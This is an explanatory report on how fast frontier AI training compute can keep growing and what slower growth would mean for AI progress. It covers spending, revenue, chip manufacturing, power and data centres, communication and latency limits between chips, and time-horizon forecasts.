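First, the leading developers' computing power has been growing faster than the world's supply of AI chips. OpenAI's grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's total roughly tripled in 2025. According to Epoch AI's newer estimates, from November, spending on compute is growing 4× a year at Anthropic and 3× at OpenAI, which has committed to spending about $50 billion in 2026. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6× over a year.

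Second, they could do this because they started with a small share. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. With the AI labs inside Google and Meta included, the total is probably still under half. Cloud customers, smaller developers and systems that choose ads and videos use much of the rest.

Third, the three developers' share of the world's compute cannot grow past 100%. If their compute grows fourfold a year and the world's grows threefold, their share doubles in about two and a half years. Starting from 25% at the end of 2025, they would have half of the world's compute by mid-2028 and all of it by late 2030. If the world's compute grows only 2.6× a year, they would have all of it by early 2029. They would have to slow down sooner, because other companies hold much of the capacity under long contracts and would want a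 high price to give it up.

Fourth, once the share stops growing, developers' compute can grow only as fast as the world's. To keep it growing fourfold, with price-performance improving 1.49× a year, worldwide capital expenditure would have to grow

4 ÷ 1.49 = 2.7× a year

The table starts from $1 trillion in 2027. It assumes that world output is $120 trillion that year and grows 5% a year before adjusting for inflation.

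| Year | Spending for 4× growth in compute | Share of world output | Spending for 2.5× growth | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $1.0 trillion | 0.8% | $1.0 trillion | 0.8% |
| 2028 | $2.7 trillion | 2% | $1.7 trillion | 1.3% |
| 2029 | $7.3 trillion | 6% | $2.8 trillion | 2% |
| 2030 | $20 trillion | 14% | $4.7 trillion | 3% |

Roughly a quarter of the world's output goes to investment of all kinds, including homes, roads, factories and power stations. If compute keeps growing fourfold a year, AI would need more than half of that investment by 2030. Better chips wouldn't change the conclusion much. Even if price-performance doubled every year, spending would still have to reach $8 trillion by 2030.

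The table starts the fast phase rather early. By You's estimate, developers can keep taking a larger share until about the end of the decade, so worldwide spending doesn't need to grow 2.7× a year until then. If spending grew 70% a year until 2029 and 2.7× a year afterwards, it would reach $20 trillion only a year later, in 2031 instead of 2030.

Growth in the supply of chips has already slowed once. The computing power of newly sold AI chips grew about sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100 after the success of ChatGPT, before settling at 2.5× a year. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before a new generation of chips. Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July. Broadcom's shipments of TPUs doubled between the second and third quarters of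 2026, to about 2 million H100-equivalents, which is more computing power than OpenAI had in total at the end of 2025.

The 2.5× rate fits the spending figures, since 70% more money and 49% better price-performance multiply to 2.5×. So the supply of compute will keep growing at this rate only if budgets keep growing 70% a year. If spending rose 37% in 2027, as Fitzgerald's trillion dollars implies, new capacity would grow about 2.0×. If the cloud companies kept their spending in line with operating cash flow, new capacity would grow about 1.8×.

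You's argument applies to all the compute a developer uses, of which the largest training run takes only a small part. The 16 million H100-equivalents probably running worldwide at the end of 2025 could have done about 5.5 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days at 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision, nearly 60 times the estimated training compute of GPT-6 Astra. For a few years, a developer that wanted a much larger run could get one by cutting back on experiments and services, whatever happened to the world's supply.

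### Do investors wait to see returns?

Epoch AI had argued in 2025 that investment would slow much sooner. Nobody knows how much money a model trained with 1,000 times more compute would earn, so investors would be reckless to pay for one all at once. They are more likely to pay for a tenfold increase, wait for the resulting product to earn money, and then decide whether to pay for the next. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion for chips and data centres in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief.

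The wait gets longer as the projects grow, because each new scale requires something that takes longer to build.

| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented GPUs | under $30 million | almost none |
| Its own GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre and its power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
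| An upgraded chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in investment adds roughly a year to lead times. OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, growing about 2.2× a year. At that rate, the total would reach $1 trillion around 2030, but longer lead times would delay that to around 2035.

Each tenfold increase adds a year to the time a step takes, and growth of 2.2× is about a third of a tenfold increase. So if each step of 2.2× has to wait for the one before, each takes about four months longer than the last. Reaching $1 trillion from $15 billion takes 5.3 steps, and by then the extra months add up to nearly five years, even though the total growth is less than two tenfold increases. The result depends heavily on the assumption of a year per tenfold increase. Epoch AI allows that it could be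 as little as four months per tenfold increase, which would bring the date forward to about 2032.

This slowdown did not happen in 2026. The argument implied that OpenAI's investment would grow by less than 2.2× a year, but its compute spending roughly tripled, and Anthropic's grew even faster. Epoch AI found that the record for the most computing power in one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3× a year.

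Investors have committed money sooner than the argument assumed. Monthly revenue from a developer's existing products gives lenders some idea of demand long before the next data centre opens. Companies also start new projects while earlier ones are still under construction. Lenders have kept some control over the pace, however. Those financing Anthropic's TPUs will release their money in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the chips arrive. These lenders are investing in steps, as Epoch AI expected, but the steps are about a month apart.

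Epoch AI also thought that slower investment would take a year or two to affect training runs, because developers could use more of their compute for training. So far, investment has instead sped up, while the largest runs have probably grown more slowly.

One year is not a full test, because no developer is yet large enough to need new chip factories of its own. If OpenAI's annual spending kept tripling from $50 billion in 2026, it would pass $300 billion in 2028. The four or five years needed to bring a new chip factory into production would be much harder to work around than delays in building a data centre.

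### What AI revenue can pay for

Revenue has grown about as fast as compute. OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning at a rate of $30 billion a year at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). The two companies' combined revenue tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025. Growth may have slowed a little during 2026, since revenue nearly doubled in the first three months and then took about four months to double again, but the reported dates and amounts are too rough to be sure.

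| | Annual rate of revenue, mid-2026 | Spending on compute |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | about $65 billion | nearly $40 billion a year in Q3 2026 |
| OpenAI | over $40 billion | about $50 billion in 2026 |

Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter was more than $11.5 billion, and it made its first profit (Lipschultz and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter*). On these figures, Anthropic can pay for its compute out of sales, although its accounting makes its revenue look slightly higher. It counts the full price of what customers buy through cloud platforms, while OpenAI counts only its own share. OpenAI's loss grew faster than its revenue that quarter, according to TNW's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*. OpenAI still depends on investors to cover its losses.

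The industry as a whole is much further from covering its costs. An estimate cited by You and Bye puts the entire market for generative AI at close to $200 billion a year, a fifth of what companies are spending on AI chips and data centres. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the industry, because the equipment lasts for years and some of it improves advertising, which isn't in the revenue figure. If revenue tripled every year while capital expenditure grew 70%, revenue would catch up in about three years, when both were around $4.5 trillion a year, and investors might wait that long. If revenue only doubled every year, catching up would take about ten years, and investors would be very unlikely to wait.

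Revenue growth could therefore justify another year or two of rising budgets, but it would not be enough to support fourfold growth in compute at the end of the decade. Even if revenue tripled every year from $200 billion in mid-2026, it would reach only about $16 trillion in mid-2030. By You's argument, that year's chips and data centres alone would cost $20 trillion.

Revenue also gives some idea of how far spending might fall. You and Bye argue that if OpenAI and Anthropic pass $300 billion a year in 2027, AI will eventually become a trillion-dollar industry even if models stop improving that August. Google spends about 40% of its revenue on capital expenditure. A trillion-dollar industry that spent the same share would spend $400 billion a year, less than half of the current total. Computing power per dollar would have to improve for about two years before $400 billion bought as much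 new computing power as companies buy now.

### Could AI speed up the economy enough?

You accepted that spending could keep pace with fourfold growth in compute if AI began to speed up the economy dramatically. AI systems that did the work of employees would let output grow with the number of chips instead of the number of people, and a bigger economy could afford more chips.

If the world is willing to spend at most 5% of its output on AI, spending that grows 2.7× a year would rise from 0.8% of output to that limit in under two years. After that, spending could keep growing at the same rate only if output also grew 2.7× a year, or 170%. The fastest-growing large economies have sustained about 10% a year. A one-time doubling of the world economy would allow only about eight more months of growth in spending.

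The generative AI market's revenue equals less than 0.2% of world output, though revenue is only a rough guide to how much AI adds to the economy. According to You and Bye, if OpenAI and Anthropic kept tripling their revenue every year, their combined revenue would match the world economy's current annual growth in less than four years and its current size in about six. The second figure isn't meant as a forecast.

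Building data centres also adds to GDP, but that boost would reverse if investment fell, so it can't pay for the investment. For fourfold growth in compute to last into the 2030s, AI would have to make people and companies more productive, and within about four years the gains would have to be larger than any in history.

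## Chip factories, electricity and communication between chips

Even with unlimited money, developers need factories to make the chips, electricity to run them and networks to connect them. In 2024 Epoch AI examined whether these requirements would allow training compute to keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. At that rate, the largest run of 2030 would take about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, 10,000 times as much as GPT-4. Epoch AI concluded that such a run would probably be feasible.

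### Separate ceilings for 2030

The researchers took each possible limit on its own and estimated the largest run it would allow. The ranges are 80% confidence intervals.

| Limit | Expected supply in 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across linked sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips available for training | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
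| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Communication delays | – | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

They projected the total supply of power and chips, then estimated how much one developer could use for one training run. US data centres of all kinds had about 40 gigawatts of capacity in 2024, and forecasts implied about 90 by 2030. Ordinary computing would need 60, leaving 30 for AI. The best-supplied company might have a third of that and use 80% of its share, about 8 gigawatts, for one run.

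Epoch AI estimated that the run would need about 6 gigawatts, scaling up from Meta's Llama 3.1, which used 16,000 H100s with a total power capacity of 27 megawatts. A run with 5,000 times as much computation would need only about 200 times as much power, because chips would be four times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic would double their speed and the run would last three times as long. Power was the tightest limit, but there would be just enough for the run. Chip supply was the second-tightest, with a central estimate that it would allow a run of 9 × 10^29 FLOP.

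The projection has held up well so far. Fourfold growth a year from the largest run of mid-2024 gives roughly 10^27 FLOP for September 2026, and the estimate for GPT-6 Astra is 9.4 × 10^26. Grok 3 used more compute than projected for its date, but the largest runs have since returned to the projected level. Supplies of chips and power, however, have grown faster than Epoch AI assumed.

Training text was the least certain limit. Developers measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Under a rule of thumb called Chinchilla scaling, a model uses compute best when it trains on about 20 tokens per connection, so compute grows with the square of the data. Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens, 30 times as many as the largest known training set. That would be enough for a run of 8 × 10^28 FLOP, but a run of 2 × 10^29 would need about 800 trillion.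 Images and video might triple the supply. Models can also write training data, though Epoch AI guessed that generating it would roughly double the compute needed. The recent shift towards post-training probably makes a shortage of text less urgent, because models can learn from solving problems as well as from reading.

### From wafers to finished chips

TSMC gets about 28 working H100 dies from each silicon wafer. It then mounts the dies next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on a base with very dense wiring, a stage called advanced packaging. TSMC calls its version CoWoS. Other companies, led by SK Hynix, make the memory. A shortage of wafers, packaging or memory will delay the finished chip.

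In 2024, packaging and memory were scarce but wafers were not. Epoch AI calculated that two million H100s, the upper end of the range expected for that year, would use only about 5% of the capacity of TSMC's 5-nanometre processes.

| Stage | Supply as of 2024 | Growth then expected per year |
|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge wafers | about 2.2 million a year | 5–20% |
| Advanced packaging (CoWoS) | 33,000–35,000 wafers a month by the end of the year | 60% until 2026 |
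| High-bandwidth memory | nearly sold out until 2026 | 45–60% |

Under these plans, memory was the most likely of the three to be scarcest in 2026, because one forecast showed its output growing only 45% a year, while TSMC planned to expand packaging by 60%. This is only an inference, and the plans are now two years old. Much of the early growth in HBM also came from converting ordinary memory production lines, which manufacturers can't do indefinitely.

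Suppliers seem to have expanded faster than planned. The total computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown 2.5× a year since 2024. If the speed of each die improved 1.44× a year, as Epoch AI assumed, the number of dies must have grown about 1.7× a year. The world had between 1.5 and 3.5 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2024 and about 20 million by the end of 2025. Epoch AI thought a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would require a world supply of about 100 million. If the stock grew 2.5× a year, it would pass that number in late 2027.

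Wafer supply is now a more serious concern. If manufacturers sell 30 million H100-equivalents in 2026, the world's stock would reach 50 million. A Blackwell die is equivalent to about 1.25 H100s, so a wafer with 28 dies provides about 35 H100-equivalents, and 30 million would take about 860,000 wafers. If TSMC's output of 5- and 3-nanometre wafers has grown 10% a year since early 2024, AI chips would be using about a third of it, compared with the fifth that Epoch AI had assumed.

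That share can only triple once. If the number of AI dies keeps growing 1.7× a year and wafer output grows 10 to 20%, AI would need every leading-edge wafer TSMC makes by about 2029, leaving none for phones or laptops. After that, the supply of AI computing power could grow only through new factories and better dies. Epoch AI estimated that TSMC could expand its total wafer output by 27% a year if it raised capital expenditure by 50% a year. With dies that get 1.44× faster each year, the supply would grow about 1.8× a year, well below the current 2.5×. Intel and Samsung could add to it, but both are still trying to catch up with TSMC.

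A new leading-edge factory has a lead time of four to five years, so one meant to relieve a shortage in 2030 has to be under way about now. Customers could afford to pay for more factories. TSMC had spent about $150 billion on capital expenditure over five years, according to *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, and Nvidia's earnings for 2025 alone could have covered the last three years of that spending. But TSMC has good reason to be more cautious than its customers, because it would be left with half-empty factories if demand for AI fell, whereas Nvidia could order fewer wafers.

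### The largest sites

Two data centres now have more than a gigawatt of IT power, the capacity that supplies the computers themselves. The largest is SpaceXAI's (formerly xAI's) Colossus 2 in Memphis. The current figures in the table come from Epoch AI, and the planned ones from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*.

| Site | Main users | IT power, late November 2026 | H100-equivalents | Planned IT power |
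|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI, Anthropic | 1,246 MW | 1.48 million | 1,531 MW in 2027 |
| New Carlisle | Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 0.82 million | 1,925 MW in 2028 |
| Stargate Abilene | OpenAI | 824 MW | 1.02 million | – |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 MW | 0.77 million | – |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft, OpenAI | 636 MW | 0.77 million | – |

Cooling and other equipment add another 20 to 50%. The estimates rely heavily on satellite images of cooling equipment, and Epoch AI expects about 80% of the estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The largest planned site, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

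In a 2024 study, Epoch AI expected the largest sites of 2030 to have between 1 and 5 gigawatts, so the industry reached the low end of the range about four years early. Total supply is also ahead of the forecast. The 99 sites that Epoch AI now tracks, most of them in the United States, have a combined capacity of 20.4 gigawatts including cooling. That is already two-thirds of the 30 gigawatts it expected US AI data centres to have in 2030. Epoch AI says its database covers only about 46% of the world's AI computing capacity. Arnold (2026) reported in *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed* that more than 23 gigawatts of data-centre capacity was under construction worldwide.

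Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt site takes about 2.1 years to build. Individual sites vary from 1 to 3.6 years, according to its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Epoch AI counts from when satellite images or permits show workers clearing the land to when the site can draw a gigawatt. This leaves out the time a developer spends finding land and arranging a power supply before construction, which can take longer than construction itself.

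### Will the largest site keep doubling every seven months?

The record for computing power at one site doubled every seven months from August 2024, but construction plans imply slower growth. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that the record would rise from 1.1 million H100-equivalents at Colossus 2 in July 2026 to 3.7 million at Meta's Hyperion, in Louisiana, in January 2028. At that rate, the record would double about every ten months, or grow 2.3× a year. Epoch AI describes this as a return to trend after a quiet year. The planned 3.7 million is within its prediction interval but about 30% below the 5.3 million that the fitted trend gives for that date.

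Some of the projected capacity is already late or smaller than expected. Epoch AI had projected that four sites would each have about a million H100-equivalents or more by mid-November. Colossus 2 and Abilene did, but Prometheus had 770,000, and QTS Cedar Rapids in Iowa, projected to have 990,000, was not among the five largest sites. Cedar Rapids matters because it and Hyperion are the two sites supposed to bring the record back to trend. Colossus 2, however, had about a third more computing power than projected for July.

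For now, the largest sites can do far more computation than the largest training runs use. At 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision, Colossus 2 could do about 5 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, more than five times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra, and Hyperion could do about 1.3 × 10^28. If training compute grew fivefold a year from GPT-6 Astra, it would reach Hyperion's figure in spring 2028, around the time Hyperion could finish such a run. A developer willing to devote a whole site to one model could therefore sustain fivefold annual growth until then. After that, a site that grows 2.3× a year would fall behind.

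### Waiting for the grid

Developers can build data centres faster than utilities can connect them. Epoch AI found in 2024 that new power plants in the United States had recently waited about five years for permission to connect to the grid, that transmission lines took about ten years to complete, and that large transformers took up to two years to arrive. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, reports that US projects still move faster than those in most other countries, but that grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition increasingly constrain them.

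Some of the requests for electricity in the queue are for "phantom" data centres, which developers have no firm plans to build, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). These requests make it harder for utilities to tell how much capacity they need to add.

Many developers avoid the queue for a grid connection by generating their own power, usually from natural gas. Gas is fairly cheap and available all day, and the plants are quick to build, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers* (2026) found that the largest projects proposed in the first half of 2026 still planned to operate entirely off-grid.

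But this moves the shortage from grid connections to turbines. By late 2025, the backlog of gas turbine orders stretched into the early 2030s, according to *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big*. A developer with no turbines on order may have to buy someone else's place in the queue or find another source of power. Sites due to open by 2028 have probably arranged most of their supply already, so the shortage should mainly affect later sites.

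The cost of power plants is unlikely to stop training runs from growing. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that building and running gas plants for a training run would add about 20% to the cost of the chips, rising to 40% by 2030 because the price of computing is falling faster than the energy it needs. The United States added about 25 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity a year between 2000 and 2010. Repeating that would require more turbine factories and gas pipelines, and several years' notice.

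### Training across several sites

A developer that can't get enough power at one site can split a training run across several. Each site trains its own copy of the model on a different part of the data. The sites then exchange their corrections to the model and apply the combined result to every copy, so the copies stay identical. They need to make this exchange only once per training step, which makes long distances manageable.

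Epoch AI considered an extreme case in which 11,000 kilometres of fibre links sites across the United States. Light takes about 55 milliseconds to travel round this loop, and each exchange of data between the sites requires two trips. A 300-day run would have time for about 240 million exchanges. If the model were trained on 60 million tokens between exchanges, the delay alone would limit the run to 6 × 10^31 FLOP.

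The amount of data is a tighter limit. Training a model with 16 trillion connections means sharing 16 trillion corrections at every step. Each exchange would take about 5 seconds over one high-end network switch of 2024, which would limit a 300-day run to 3 × 10^28 FLOP. Other things being equal, the limit rises in proportion to the capacity of the links. Epoch AI expected links of 4 to 20 petabits a second by 2030, enough for runs of 3 × 10^29 to 2 × 10^31 FLOP. A 6,000-kilometre transatlantic cable that carries 0.2 petabits a second cost $165 million, so twenty of them would provide 4 petabits a second for $3.3 billion, which is small compared with a computing budget of hundreds of billions.

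Google trained Gemini 1.0 Ultra across more than one data centre in 2023, though it didn't disclose how far apart they were. Linking whole campuses was still uncommon in mid-2026, and the only examples Epoch AI knew of were smaller than the largest runs. Interest is growing, and *Data Centers 2026* points to Google's clusters around Omaha and Columbus. Epoch AI's figures for four Google sites in and near Omaha add up to about 500,000 H100-equivalents in mid-2026, more than three times the computing power of the largest site.

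Spreading a training run across linked sites makes local power shortages much less important, but it doesn't add to the national supply of electricity or chips. It also makes the run harder to coordinate, since a failure at one site can hold up the others.

### Why a run can't simply use more chips

In each step of training, the training program runs the model on a batch of text, measures the errors in its predictions and adjusts its connections slightly. The next step starts from the adjusted model, so two steps can't run at the same time. Within a step, each piece of text also has to pass through the model's layers in order. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, list four ways to divide the work of a step among chips.

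- In data parallelism, groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and process part of the batch.
- In pipeline parallelism, different chips hold different layers and pass their results along.
- In tensor parallelism, several chips share the multiplications in one layer and exchange results after almost every one.
- In expert parallelism, chips hold different "experts", sub-networks that each process only some of the text.

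Large runs combine these methods. For example, the training run for Falcon-180B, an open model from 2023, split the batch 64 ways, the layers 8 ways and each layer's multiplications 8 ways, for a total of 64 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 chips.

Dividing the work more finely leaves each chip with smaller grids of numbers to multiply. Multiplying two grids that are d numbers wide and d high takes about 2d³ FLOP but requires moving only about 3d² numbers to and from memory. Halving d therefore cuts the arithmetic to an eighth but the data movement only to a quarter. In 8-bit arithmetic, an H100 can do about 300 multiplications and 300 additions in the time it takes to move one byte, so it needs grids about 900 numbers wide to avoid waiting for data from memory. Smaller grids also leave it waiting for data from other chips, because the links between chips are slower than memory.

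Larger models make the problem worse. Under Chinchilla scaling, a model with twice as many connections needs four times as much compute, and so four times as many chips to finish in the same time. But if the batch stays the same size, each step involves only twice as much work, so each chip does half as much work per step.

A bigger batch would give the chips more work, but it helps only up to a point. The model uses the batch to estimate which way to adjust its connections, much as a pollster uses a sample to estimate public opinion. Once the estimate is accurate, more text adds little. An approximation that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph take from earlier research is

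progress per step = maximum progress ÷ (1 + critical batch size ÷ batch size)

At the critical batch size, each training step makes half the maximum possible progress. Doubling the batch size doubles the compute per step but raises progress only to two-thirds of that maximum. The critical batch size seems to grow as models improve, and how fast it grows is the most important unknown in the calculation.

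### When chips start to wait for data

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated the smallest piece of work that keeps a chip busy, given the speed of its memory and links. The number of such pieces in a step determines how many chips can work efficiently, and the number of chips determines how much they can compute in a given time. After allowing for the fact that larger models contain more pieces, they found that

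largest efficient run ∝ (batch size ÷ layers × run length × chip speed ÷ smallest efficient piece)²

For a three-month run with batches of 4 million tokens, a 100-layer model and servers with eight H100s each, the limit is about 2 × 10^28 FLOP. A fuller simulation gave the same figure for the point at which utilisation falls below 80% of what a single chip can achieve. The limit for the older A100 is slightly higher, at 3 × 10^28, because the H100 improved arithmetic speed more than memory and links. For models divided into experts, the H100's limit rises to 7 × 10^28.

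Runs can go beyond this point at a higher cost, but utilisation then falls roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips. Doubling the chips would lower utilisation by 16 to 21% but still make the run about 1.6 to 1.7 times as fast.

The limit is also quite uncertain, because it depends on the square of the batch size. It assumes batches of 4 million tokens, the size used for GPT-3, but GPT-4's reportedly reached 60 million, which would raise the limit 225-fold, to more than 10^30 FLOP. A study by Zhang and colleagues also suggested that batches could grow faster than Erdil and Schneider-Joseph had assumed. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* calculates that this faster growth would move the fall in utilisation from 2 × 10^28 to 3 × 10^30 FLOP, so the lower figure looks pessimistic.

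Better hardware would help most if several parts improved together. In the simulation, cutting all delays to a tenth raised the H100's limit to 10^29 FLOP. Making the links between all chips as fast as those within one server raised it to 4 × 10^29, and doing both raised it to 5 × 10^31. But the combined result is the least likely, because delays have improved more slowly since 2017 than any other relevant measure of chip performance.

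### The latency wall

Eventually a run meets a limit that more chips cannot overcome even at low utilisation. When chips share the work of each layer, they have to exchange results after every multiplication. Each multiplication and exchange takes at least about 9 microseconds, however small the pieces are. With two multiplications per layer, and one pass forwards and one backwards through 120 layers, a training step takes at least

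4 × 120 × 9 microseconds = 4.3 milliseconds

A three-month training run can therefore fit about 1.8 billion steps. At 4 million tokens per step, the model can train on about 7 × 10^15 tokens. At 20 tokens per connection, that is enough for a model with nearly 400 trillion connections. Training takes six FLOP per connection per token, so the largest possible run is about 2 × 10^31 FLOP.

Epoch AI's 2024 study gave a range of 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 FLOP. Its assumptions are very different from those behind the calculation above, although the two results look compatible. The table compares that calculation with one of the study's worked examples, for a cluster of 300 million H100s. The number of layers in the second column is implied by the study's other figures.

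| | Three-month wall | 2024 study's example | Effect on the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run length | 3 months | 9 months | 9 times higher |
| Batch size | 4 million tokens | 60 million tokens | 225 times higher |
| Minimum delay per layer, per step | 36 microseconds | 400 microseconds | about 120 times lower |
| Layers | 120 | about 730 | about 37 times lower |
| Largest run | 2 × 10^31 FLOP | 7 × 10^30 FLOP | |

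The longer run and larger batch raise the ceiling about 2,000-fold, but the longer delay and additional layers lower it by more than 4,000-fold. The delay is longer in the study's example mainly because its network is a tree, in which messages between servers pass through several levels of switches. More direct connections between servers would avoid much of this delay. The study also assumed that larger models would have many more layers. The three-month calculation keeps both the number of layers and the batch size fixed, assuming that growth in one would roughly cancel growth in the other. The study's full range also allows for runs as short as two months and for batches that grow with the model.

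Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also arrive at 3 × 10^30 FLOP, but as the point at which delays start to reduce utilisation, which is about a ninth of the compute at the latency wall. They consider their estimates accurate only to within a factor of 10 to 100.

If training compute grows fivefold a year from GPT-6 Astra, it will reach 2 × 10^28 FLOP in the second half of 2028 and the latency wall in late 2032. At the recent rate of 1.9× a year, it would reach 2 × 10^28 FLOP in 2031 and the latency wall in about 2042. A training run that large would cost about $14 trillion at the prices in the earlier H100 example, or more than $1 trillion in 2032 if price-performance kept improving by 49% a year.

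## What slower compute growth would mean for AI progress

Limits on funding and chip manufacturing capacity will probably slow the growth of training compute long before limits on communication between chips do. How much that would slow AI progress depends on why models have been improving. Slower growth would delay new abilities by years if most of the improvement came from more compute, but by much less if it came from better methods that developers can keep finding without more compute.

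### Opposite conclusions from the same trend

In 2018 Carey calculated that compute could not keep doubling every 3.5 months for long, but that a few more years at that rate would take the largest training run past some rough estimates of the computation in a human brain.

| Milestone | What Carey counted | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Human childhood | One brain for 18 years, at 10^18 FLOP/s | 6 × 10^26 |
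| AlphaGo Zero's games | One brain playing 2.5 million hour-long games of Go, or about 285 years | 9 × 10^27 |
| Evolution of the brain | 10^25 neurons for a billion years | at least 3 × 10^41 |

Carey expected the largest run to pass the childhood milestone by early 2022 if the trend continued. On current estimates, it did so about four years later, between Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra. But the 10^18 FLOP/s figure is only the median of published estimates, which range from 3 × 10^13 to 10^25. Passing the milestone also means little by itself, because Carey's comparison assumes that the AI learns as efficiently as a brain, from similar data and with similar built-in knowledge.

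In *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, a later guest post for AI Impacts, Garfinkel drew the opposite conclusion. If compute had been growing faster than people realised, each unit of it had achieved less than they thought. And if that growth was unsustainable, progress would soon slow, with AI still at a disappointing level. Garfinkel pointed out that people in other fields usually take rapidly rising research costs as a bad sign. Drug companies, for example, worry that they keep spending more without discovering drugs any faster.

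Carey and Garfinkel agreed that compute was growing extremely fast and that this couldn't last. They differed on whether some total amount of compute would be nearly enough for human-level AI. If there is such a threshold, fast growth brings us closer to it, even if that growth later stops. Garfinkel thought a convincing case would have to estimate the threshold from independent evidence, show that compute would reach it before the money ran out, and show that little else was needed. He doubted that anyone could do all three.

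Garfinkel's prediction has had little chance to come true, because training compute kept growing four- to fivefold a year until early 2025.

### How long the delays could be

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much a slowdown would delay particular abilities. It uses the time horizon, a measure from METR, a research group that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that the model completes half of the time. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

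In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Algorithms improve through experiments, which also use compute, and new ideas may get harder to find. With growth rates as natural logarithms, and with the values they estimate or cite, the model becomes

growth in algorithmic efficiency = 0.95 × growth in experimental compute

growth in time horizon = 0.45 × (growth in training compute + growth in algorithmic efficiency)

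If training and experiments each keep a fixed share of a developer's research compute, halving the growth rate of that compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. OpenAI's research compute and its models' time horizons grew at nearly the same rate between 2018 and 2025, so the model of AI progress implies that time horizons will keep doubling about as often as research compute does.

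| Growth in research compute | Time horizon doubles every | Time for a 100-fold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3× a year (roughly OpenAI's past trend) | 7 months | 3.9 years |
| 2.5× a year (recent growth in new AI chips) | 9 months | 5.0 years |
| 1.8× a year (if cloud companies spend only their cash flow) | 14 months | 7.8 years |
| 1.49× a year (a constant budget) | 21 months | 11.6 years |

Whitfill and colleagues based their projection on OpenAI's spending forecasts, under which compute stays close to its past trend until about 2028 and then falls below it. Models would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, instead of in 2029 if the past trend continued. Reaching an 80% success rate would be delayed by seven years.

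A slowdown would delay harder milestones more because more of the progress toward them would happen after it began. If compute growth halved at the start of 2028, a milestone due at the start of 2029 would arrive one year late, and one due in 2033 would arrive five years late.

To test part of the model, the researchers compared different-sized models within Meta's Llama 3.1 family and within Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, because models in each family share the same algorithms but differ in training compute. Time horizons rose fairly steadily over about four orders of magnitude of compute, then levelled off somewhat at the highest amounts. If that levelling off is real, a one-week time horizon would arrive seven years late instead of two.

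The test supports only the second equation, not the assumption that algorithms improve only as fast as experimental compute grows, which accounts for almost half of the projected slowdown. That assumption can't be tested against the historical record either, because compute, staff and data all grew together. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference, since halving compute growth then slows the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But OpenAI's staff grew only 1.6× a year, and AI systems that could do research would multiply much faster. Whitfill and colleagues exclude a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster on the same chips. If that began, their forecast would no longer apply.

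Vladimir Nesov also expects a slowdown after about 2028. He projects that data centres with 2 gigawatts of Nvidia's Rubin chips will allow pre-training runs of roughly 2 × 10^28 FLOP, about 900 times GPT-4's. After that, he expects growth to depend mainly on how much compute each dollar buys, unless an AI company earns about $1 trillion a year. Even then, chipmakers might need until the mid-2030s to supply the next big increase.

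The exception no longer seems remote. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $65 billion a year in mid-2026, and if it tripled every year it would pass $1 trillion around the end of 2028. But if spending growth slows, price-performance could also improve more slowly, because chip companies fund research from their sales.

### Recent progress has been faster than the model predicts

Time horizons now double about every 3.5 months, according to *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's updated estimates. OpenAI's total compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, that growth would double time horizons roughly every six months.

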